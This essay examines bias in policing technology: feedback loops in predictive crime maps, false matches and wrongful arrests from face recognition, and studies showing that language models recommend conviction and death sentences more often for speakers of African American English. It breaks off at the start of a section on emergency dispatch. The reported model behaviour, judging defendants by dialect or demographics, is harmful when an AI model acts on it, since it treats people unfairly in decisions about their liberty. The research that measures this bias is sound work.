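A model could forecast next month's police records perfectly and still be wrong about where crime happens. If 90% of patrols go to one of two districts with equal crime, about 90% of the crimes that patrols discover will come from that district. A perfect forecast of the records will therefore give it a 90% share, and a police force that assigns patrols to match will produce the same records again. Like a perfect predictor of rearrests, the model would pass any test against those records. To do better, it would need data on where officers had patrolled, and someone would have to design it to estimate crime instead of predicting records.

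One remedy is to correct for patrol intensity. In the example, suppose officers make 900 visits to the first district and 100 to the second, and find a crime on one visit in ten. They will record 90 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. Ensign and colleagues would keep each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. That leaves 9 records from each district, which matches their equal crime rates. The correction only filters the data, so a police force could apply it without changing the software. In simulations it brought PredPol's predictions to around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

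The correction requires a log of where officers went. The Markup asked 38 police departments for such logs, and only the one in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough to analyse (*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software*, 2023). The correction also assumes that a visit is equally likely to uncover a given crime in either district. If officers search people more aggressively in one district, the correction will not remove the resulting bias.

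The other remedy is to learn from crimes that the public reports, because a victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for a mixture of discovered and reported crimes. It gives these long-run results:

| Records the system learns from | Patrols to the busier district, rates 10% and 11% | Patrols to the busier district, rates 10% and 20% |
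|---|---|---|
| Patrol discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and public reports, weighted equally | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| Public reports only (the correct share) | 52.4% | 66.7% |

Giving public reports even half the weight removes most of the problem, although some distortion remains when the districts differ a lot. These figures assume that people in both districts report the same fraction of crimes.

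Victim reports probably don't show accurately where crime happens. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites US government statistics showing that victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to police in 2022, and that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report than white and better-off ones. If residents report 50% of burglaries in one district and 40% in another, equal numbers of burglaries will appear in the data as a split of 56 to 44. Distrust of the police could push the error the other way by discouraging reports. The feedback loop can also return if people report more when they see officers around, because sending officers to a district would then increase the reports from it. For drug possession, using victim reports hardly helps, since there is usually no victim to make one.

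### A field trial in Los Angeles

The main evidence against the charge of racial bias comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes. Either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the boxes, at random, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests on the two kinds of day. (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.)

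The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were flat or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's boxes, but more crime happened there too, and arrests per crime were no higher than in the analysts' boxes.

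This is better evidence of what officers do with a map than a simulation is, but it compares software with analysts. If both sent patrols disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the arrests under each would look alike. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

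The trial also hardly tested the feedback loop. The software learned from burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims, so the extra arrests in its boxes did not feed back into its predictions. The trial therefore already had one of the two remedies in place, and its result is compatible with the urn model. Brantingham and colleagues wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" if such a system switched to arrests or to offences that officers choose whether to pursue.

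### The end of PredPol

The Markup's investigation of 38 US jurisdictions found that crime prediction software disproportionately sent patrols to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Yet in the 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrest rates in an area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day.

One possible reason is that Plainfield's officers did not follow the predictions, which therefore could not change the records. During almost ten months in 2018, officers entered a predicted box at the relevant time in only 129 of 23,760 cases, and officials insisted that even those were coincidences.

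With so few visits, The Markup could also measure accuracy without worrying that patrols had deterred the predicted crimes. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 remaining predictions matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift, a success rate below half a percent. The rate is low partly because the software issued about 80 predictions a day, while the town recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. Even if that many predictions had been perfect, only about 1.4% would have succeeded if each crime could match only one prediction. But the number of predictions doesn't explain why the software anticipated only 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%.

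In October 2023 The Markup reported that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it did not buy the prediction code. PredPol's poor accuracy may have limited the harm it did. A later system that officers trusted would have more influence over where they go, and so over what they record.

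### British crime maps and profiles

The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced one such later system in August 2025, an interactive map of England and Wales that predicts where crime will happen. The map has £4 million in initial funding and is meant to be fully operational by 2030. It would combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes the next phase, which will show street by street where theft, anti-social behaviour, knife crime, crimes against shops and violence against women and girls are concentrated.

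The risk of a feedback loop differs among these crimes. Shops and victims report most of the thefts that police know about, whereas police often find knives by searching people. A map that learned from those searches would direct officers to places where they already search people. Neither announcement includes a plan to correct for how heavily each area is patrolled. The programme plans to test the map in pilots that include community projects as well as policing. Sending youth workers instead of patrols would generate fewer new police records.

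Other British projects make predictions about people. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* revealed a Homicide Prediction Project that uses police and government data to profile people at risk of committing murder. Officials have since renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". According to Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025), the ministry told Statewatch that the project studies which offender characteristics increase that risk, so it is not evidence that police already act on such predictions.

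Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reports that the head of the College of Policing has proposed using predictive tools to find the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice also set out plans to identify children at risk of offending. Key4biz's *UK, l'AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile* describes a system that would combine health, school, welfare, social services and police data and alert those services to the children most likely to become involved in crime. The stated aim is early support, and an expert panel is to examine the ethics and the risk of entrenching racial stereotypes. But a flagged child may be watched more closely, and more of that child's misbehaviour will then be recorded.

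### What Article 5(1)(d) bans

The EU's AI Act treats predictions about people differently from predictions about places. Article 5(1)(d) bans selling, putting into service or using a system that predicts a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban would cover a tool that picked out likely burglars from their age, address and debts.

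The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Detectives who have a suspect's fingerprints from a burglary could therefore use AI to help evaluate the case. The word "solely" also narrows the ban, because a tool that combines a profile with facts about a person's conduct may fall outside it.

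The article has no exception for accurate systems. The Act's recitals base the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have done. Even if 95 of every 100 people flagged by a profile went on to offend, the authorities would have treated all 100 as suspects before they had done anything. This is close to an in-principle objection. The British campaign group Open Rights Group also makes it in *End Pre-Crime*, along with the contingent objection that flawed police data makes over-policed communities look more criminal.

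The article does not bind the UK, which has left the EU. Within the EU, it does not cover maps like PredPol's, no matter how skewed the underlying records are, because they assess places rather than individuals.

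## Face recognition and wrongful arrest

Police use predictive maps to decide where to patrol. They mostly use face recognition after a crime, when they have a picture of the offender but no name. They then run what engineers call a one-to-many search:

1. An investigator chooses a probe photo, such as a still from a security camera.
2. Software turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. Two photos of the same person should produce similar templates.
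3. The software compares this template with the template of every photo in a gallery, such as a database of mugshots, and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It returns a candidate list, which contains either every face above a set threshold or a fixed number of the highest scorers.
5. A human reviewer compares the candidates with the probe and decides whether any of them is worth investigating.

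One-to-one verification is easier than a one-to-many search, which compares a face with photos of many people. A phone or passport gate verifies a face against the stored photo of one person, and a false match lets an impostor in. In live scanning, cameras compare the face of everyone who walks past with a watchlist of wanted people, and an alert can lead officers to stop someone within seconds. Most known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the US began with a one-to-many search.

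A similarity score is one program's measure of how alike two faces are, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project explained to a court in Nevada, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. People easily misread a score of 93% as a 93% chance that two photos show the same person. The chance that a candidate is the offender also depends on how many other people were in the gallery.

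### Why gallery size matters

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Multiplying it by the number of photos in the gallery gives the expected number of false matches in one search.

| False match rate | Photos in gallery | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 |
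| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 10 |

A tenfold better algorithm therefore does not reduce false matches if the gallery also grows tenfold. Police galleries are already large. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Florida's holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photos. Clearview AI, a company that sells searches to police, has copied billions of photos from the internet. At the better rate in the table, every billion photos would add about 100 false matches.

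Even a search that returns only one name can identify an innocent person. Suppose that half of all offenders are in the gallery, that the software always recognises those who are, and that each search produces one false match on average. A lone candidate is either the offender, in a search with no false matches, or the only false match in a search where the offender is not in the gallery. If false matches occur independently, a search has a 37% chance of producing none and the same chance of producing exactly one, so the lone candidate is as likely to be innocent as guilty. If the average falls to one false match in ten searches, the odds that the candidate is the offender rise to ten to one.

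Those odds assume the software returns only faces above a similarity threshold. If it instead returns the 50 people who look most like the probe image, at least 49 of them are the wrong people, however good the algorithm is. The closest stranger in a gallery of 100 million will also usually resemble the offender more than the closest in 10 million, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

The number of false matches also depends on who is in the gallery. Software tends to confuse people of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry, so a suspect will have more false matches if the gallery contains more people like him. In a mugshot gallery, innocent members of a group that police arrest more readily will therefore be falsely matched more often, even when the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

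### Measured errors

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of racial bias in face analysis, tested gender classification rather than identification. Three commercial products classified 1,270 photos of parliamentarians from Africa and Europe as male or female. They misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

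Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test on newer versions of the same products. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. The companies whose errors *Gender Shades* had publicized could evidently fix much of the fault within about a year, but Amazon had not done so unprompted.

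A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 identity-matching algorithms on 18 million photos. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Several algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training photos affect the gap. In one-to-many searches, African American women were falsely matched most often, although some algorithms had no measurable gap between groups.

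NIST has kept testing, and the best software has become very accurate on good photos. By 2025 the leading algorithms, searching 12 million mugshots, missed the right person in only one or two searches per thousand. NIST set the threshold so that only 3 in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery returned anyone. That is about one false match in 4 billion comparisons, so the rates in the table above are very pessimistic for the best systems. But mugshots are well lit and taken from the front, whereas police often search with a blurred still and can lower or ignore the threshold. NIST also still finds that many algorithms have higher false match rates for some groups than for others.

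British tests show how much the threshold matters. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that two police forces used for live scanning. At the recommended threshold, about 1 in 6,000 passers-by would set off a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. As expected, the rate rose in proportion to the size of the watchlist. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower thresholds false alerts disproportionately affected Black people.

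The laboratory's test of the older software behind the Police National Database, which the government published in December 2025, found a much larger disparity. At one of the lower settings, searches for people who were not in the gallery wrongly returned somebody at these rates:

| Person in the probe photo | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
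| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The Guardian reported that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm and says independent testers found no statistically significant bias in it. That should make the trade-off less severe, but a force that wants more leads can still lower the threshold on the new software.

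### Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon

In April and May 2025 a woman used fake IDs to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photo from one ID through Clearview, which returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. According to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*, they forwarded the match to Fargo detectives but did not send it to prosecutors. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective compared surveillance video with Lipps's social media and licence photo, and she became a suspect.

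US marshals arrested her on 14 July. She spent 163 days in custody, first in Tennessee and then in North Dakota, before her lawyer's evidence led to her release on Christmas Eve. Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

*Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reported that Fargo's police chief admitted some of the mistakes. He said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also used the surveillance pictures in its search, and that they should have sent those pictures to the state's trained examiners. He maintained that they had taken investigative steps independent of AI. The court dismissed the charges without prejudice, so prosecutors can bring them again. In March 2026 the chief said that police still did not know who was involved. The two sides also dispute why Lipps spent so long in the Tennessee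 jail.

Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026, seeking $10 million. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her allegation that Heck obtained the warrant without corroborating the match. She also alleges that she did not look like the woman in the video and, according to Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026), that police presented the match as a positive identification. These allegations go further than what the police have admitted.

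A perfect algorithm might not have prevented Lipps's arrest. The police chief noted that a person whose photo appears on a fake ID is not necessarily the person who used it, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). If the fraudster had put Lipps's picture on the card, a correct match would have led detectives to the wrong woman. McConvey describes a Jacksonville case in which police arrested a man whose photos the offender had used.

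In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A police report cited a 93% face recognition match between a poor picture of the man and Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Deputies arrested Dillon at his home the following August. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

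Dillon sued in June 2026, and Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) sets out his account of the investigation. He alleges that the image used for the face recognition search was an officer's phone photo of a video screen, with the suspect's face partly in shadow. The suspect was collecting an order placed in advance, and the manager recognised him as a regular customer, but police never requested the order or payment records. A check of number-plate cameras found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the town around that time. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that Dillon also alleges the investigator left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application.

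The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the search system, denied that it had failed to train officers. It told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that results are "never 'matches'" and that arresting someone on the basis of a result alone was wrong. Dillon's amended complaint (ACLU, *First Amended Complaint*, 2026) no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. A better algorithm might have left Dillon off the list. But if the real offender was not in the gallery, it could still have returned somebody else, and whether that person was wrongly arrested would have depended on the same investigation.

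### What counts as corroboration

In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled on how much weight a face recognition match carries as evidence. Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, had spent about two weeks in jail in January 2025 over a suspicious cheque that another man had tried to cash in Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the case after Vizcay Osorio showed he had been at work in Nebraska. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports his claim that Detective Ryan Kilmer relied entirely on face recognition, then told the court only that he had used "investigative tools".

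Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He let the suit go ahead and refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. But at this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still get immunity later, depending on the evidence. Other courts can also disagree with a district judge.

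The judge compared the detective to one who arrests people on the advice of a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. He accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable, but thought that trusting either without question was much the same in principle. This suggests that a better algorithm would not remove the need for other evidence. However, he also distinguished an officer who fails to check an AI match from one who fails to check an FBI record. That distinction would be harder to maintain if courts came to regard the two as equally dependable.

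Officers can also obtain weak corroboration. Detroit police put Porcha Woodruff in a photo line-up because of a face search, then arrested her when she was eight months pregnant, after a carjacking victim picked her out. White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that in August 2025 another federal judge dismissed her lawsuit against the officer, ruling that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

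The software had already selected Woodruff because she resembled the suspect, so the victim's choice was weak confirmation. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that line-ups of this kind contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests. Better software could make such line-ups more misleading by finding closer lookalikes. Detroit no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a face search and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes a useful general test of what independent evidence would still connect the suspect to the crime without the algorithm's suggestion.

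The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy has police departments set a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups and use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. These rules would help against biased software, but not against a detective who fails to check a match. Osorio was arrested even though, under the local department's policy, a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

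### How many wrongful arrests?

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU named 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. Most were Black. Common Dreams reported at least 15 people in June. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, had counted at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

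These counts are minimums because a defendant may never learn that police ran a search. An ACLU lawyer quoted in the same article said that officers sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. In a Cleveland murder case, police did not disclose a face recognition search when they applied for a search warrant, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after her arrest in 2021, but the ACLU did not add her case to its list until 2026.

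The known victims also tended to have unusually good alibis. Lipps, Osorio and Dillon lived hundreds of miles from the crimes and had bank or work records proving where they were. An innocent person who lived nearby and spent the evening alone would have more trouble clearing their name, and might plead guilty to a lesser charge. Nobody can turn the count of known cases into an error rate, because most police forces do not publish how many searches they run or how many lead to arrests. New York's police alone used face recognition in 22,000 cases between 2017 and 2019.

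### The police case and live scanning

Police argue that face recognition gives them a lead when they would otherwise have none. Without it, they might rely on a witness's memory or a public appeal, both of which can also implicate innocent people. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's Home Office linked live scanning in London to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and reported more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database. These figures show that police find the technology useful, but not how many arrests were justified or how many suspects police would have found anyway.

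Research on the effects of police face recognition is limited. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 cities over time and found that adopting the technology was associated with lower homicide rates, but not with wider racial disparities in arrests for violence. An earlier study by some of the same researchers linked adoption to wider racial disparities in arrests overall. Cities choose whether to adopt the technology, so neither study is as convincing as a randomised trial. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that police are adopting AI rapidly with little evidence that it works.

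Live scanning has a very low error rate per face scanned, but a much higher one per alert. In a 2026 trial in Western Australia, cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. Those false alerts amounted to 0.0009% of faces but 3.8% of alerts, or about one alert in 26. The first rate is relevant to someone walking past the camera, and the second to an officer deciding how to treat a person the system has flagged. Western Australia's police do not treat an alert alone as grounds for arrest.

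An officer who takes a face recognition alert as proof can ignore even obvious evidence against it. This is automation bias, which a more accurate system could make worse. In 2023, a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed a police officer a driver's licence with his photo and a different name. The officer arrested him anyway, suspecting that he had conspired with staff at the licensing agency, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

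### When recognition works

Unlike misidentification, tracking becomes a greater concern as face recognition gets more accurate, because a camera network that reliably identifies people could reconstruct where a person worships, whom they meet and which protests they attend. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) sets out the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that police face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate.

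Police in New York identified Zuhdi Ahmed, a student accused of throwing a rock at a protest, with the help of a fire marshal who had access to Clearview. According to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*, the search used pictures from his school play, formal and graduation, although police policy allowed searches only of arrest and parole photos. A judge later dismissed the case. The search was objectionable even if it identified Ahmed correctly, because it let police search a teenager's ordinary photos.

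American law on police use of cameras to track people's movements is unsettled. In October 2026 a federal court in Oklahoma ruled that an officer needed a warrant to retrieve a month of a car's movements from number-plate cameras. Mondaq's *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated The Fourth Amendment* notes that nearly every earlier court had held otherwise. The Oklahoma court's reasoning about databases that let police reconstruct past journeys could also apply to face recognition.

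Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The ban applies however accurate the system is. Each permitted use normally needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Britain has no law specifically for police face recognition, but the Home Office has consulted on creating one.

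The Act is less strict about searches of recorded footage. Police will generally need authorisation to search for a particular suspect, but not to identify a suspect initially from evidence of a crime, and they will not be allowed to base a decision that harms someone solely on the result. These rules are among the duties for high-risk systems now postponed until December 2027. They would prohibit an arrest like the one Osorio describes, but police with authorisation could still follow a correctly identified person through months of stored video.

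## Language models that judge defendants by dialect

A risk score such as COMPAS is calculated from a fixed set of answers and records, whereas a general-purpose language model's output can depend on anything in the text it receives, including the way a person speaks. If the file contains a defendant's statement, the defendant's dialect might change the model's answer even though nobody has mentioned race.

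Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether language models judge people by their use of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *Nature* published a version of the study later that year. The newest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer tests are needed to show how much of the problem remains.

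### Matched guise probing

In the matched guise technique, which dates from around 1960, sociolinguists play recordings in two languages or dialects and ask listeners to judge the speaker's character. Hofmann and colleagues turned this into a written test for language models:

1. They took a tweet in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a standard English version of it ("I am so happy...").
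2. They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "..." tends to be
3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
4. They compared the probabilities after the two versions.

For n pairs of tweets, the association between a word x and African American English is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(x | dialect version) / p(x | standard version) ]

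If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after every dialect version and 0.2% after every standard one, q is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive q means the dialect makes the word more likely.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 such pairs. They also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things. The two sets gave similar results overall, so most of the published figures combine them. The test covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

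The five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call associations with the dialect covert prejudice and associations with the named group overt prejudice. They also tested whether the models reacted badly to any dialect, or to any departure from standard English, and concluded that neither adequately explained the results.

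### Verdicts from a tweet

The trial experiments used the same tweets as the defendant's statement. In one, the prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, quoted the tweet, and had the model complete the sentence with "acquitted" or "convicted". In the other, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between life and death.

| Model | Convicted: dialect | Convicted: standard | Death sentence: dialect | Death sentence: standard |
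|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Overall | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

T5 has no conviction results because its vocabulary lacks the two words, and its difference is the only one in the table that is not statistically significant. The overall rates mostly reflect the older models, which made up most of the versions tested. For convictions, the gap was much wider in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in GPT-2. For death sentences, GPT-4 had a smaller gap than GPT-2 (4 percentage points against 10) but a larger ratio (1.7 against 1.3). Similarly, a better risk score can narrow the gap between two groups without making their shares of the harm more equal.

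COMPAS scores may differ between racial groups partly because arrest histories differ. Arrest histories can't explain why the model judges the paired tweets differently, because the two imaginary defendants say the same thing in different dialects and the model is given no other information about them.

Hofmann and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing the probability of each outcome by its probability when the prompt contained no statement, then counting the outcome with the higher ratio. A conviction rate of 68.7% therefore means that 68.7% of the tweets pushed a model towards "convicted" more than towards "acquitted". This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of dialect, but it makes the absolute figures almost useless for predicting how often the models would convict real people.

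### Model size and human feedback

One might expect larger models to do better, since they have seen more of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the words of the tweets, and larger versions of the same model were better at predicting African American English. They then measured the strength of the stereotypes, which is the average q of the adjectives that Americans applied to Black people in a 1933 study, minus the average q of other adjectives. A strength of 0.1 means that the dialect made the stereotyped words about 10% more likely relative to the rest.

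| Model | Covert, smallest version | Covert, largest version | Overt, smallest version | Overt, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 0.118 | 0.166 | −0.058 | −0.090 |
| T5 | 0.005 | 0.113 | 0.088 | −0.091 |

Hofmann and colleagues concluded that larger models have more covert and less overt prejudice. This was true of RoBERTa and T5, but in GPT-2 neither kind changed much with size. GPT-3.5, the only model in the largest size class, had the strongest covert stereotypes in the size comparison, scoring 0.187. But it had also been trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Its predecessor GPT-3, which did not have that training, scored 0.153, slightly less than the far smaller RoBERTa. There is therefore good evidence that size did not remove the prejudice,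 but weaker evidence that size made it worse.

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 also shows what human feedback changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter openly racist text out of the training data and discourage openly racist answers, but do nothing about subtler associations, such as those in web jokes that mock the dialect. If they are right, the covert prejudice persisted because nobody was trying to remove it, and developers of later models could try to do so.

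In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce dialect bias by training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The difference in ratings shrank for about half of the traits they measured but grew for others, including intelligence.

### The dialect test on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the conviction and sentencing experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. Kondapally and colleagues repeated the part about character, asking Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, nearly all the differences favoured standard English, though many were small. The largest were for articulation, at 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

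The differences usually grew when the two versions appeared side by side, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3. A tool that compares two witnesses' accounts would be closer to this set-up, while one that reads one defendant's statement at a time is closer to the first, in which each version appeared separately.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect a tweet was in often made the bias worse. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing a tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues showed a tweet and labelled it as African American English. A model could have learned to avoid insulting Black people without learning to respect the dialect.

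In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) applied the original method to ten openly available models, using 260 sentences and a set of adjectives relevant to housing. African American English made negative words more likely in nine of the ten models when the prompt concerned a neighbour, and in all ten when it concerned a roommate. The effects were small, only modestly larger than the differences when the prompt compared a person who likes red with one who likes blue.

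The dialect also made some pairs of opposite words more likely. For a roommate, both "dirty" and "clean" became more likely, although "dirty" rose more. Part of the measured effect therefore probably comes from the text being unfamiliar to the models rather than from prejudice against the speaker. Abdullah and Orji found that the varieties of English the models predicted worst were also associated with the most negative words, which suggests that better understanding would reduce the prejudice. But their study covered only four varieties, and in the earlier study larger models understood the dialect better without becoming less prejudiced.

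### Sentences in Chinese cases

In a larger study of judicial decisions, *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues stated the defendant's characteristics outright. They started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the victim's job or the judge's religion. Sixteen models predicted prison terms for the resulting 177,100 versions. The researchers made 96 comparisons for each model and counted how many showed a statistically significant effect on the sentence. Chance alone would produce about ten at the loosest threshold they used. In the main analysis, 14 of 15 models showed significantly more of these effects than chance would explain.

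Neither newer models nor larger ones did better. But the study tested only about 15 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Most of them were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, although the one reasoning model that Hu and colleagues discuss had about as many problems as the rest.

Hu and colleagues also found that the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones had more biases. They infer that a model that learns the patterns in past judgments also learns their unfairness. In support, they note that when a defendant's sex affected the sentence, models were generally more lenient toward women, as earlier research had found human decision-makers to be. A risk score that accurately predicts arrests raises the same concern.

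At least part of the pattern may arise simply because accurate models are steadier, which makes the same amount of bias easier to detect. If the prison sentences a model predicts vary a lot for no reason, fewer of its biases will reach statistical significance. Raising the setting that controls randomness did lower the number of significant biases. None of the models was accurate in any ordinary sense, since their predictions were off by more than five years on average.

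### Emergency calls

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of language models on a police task. It covered 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model read transcripts of invented emergency calls and chose one of five priority levels. The transcripts came in 15 pairs, and the two in each pair differed in a single detail, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man. Each model judged every transcript 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, which gave 19,800 answers in total.

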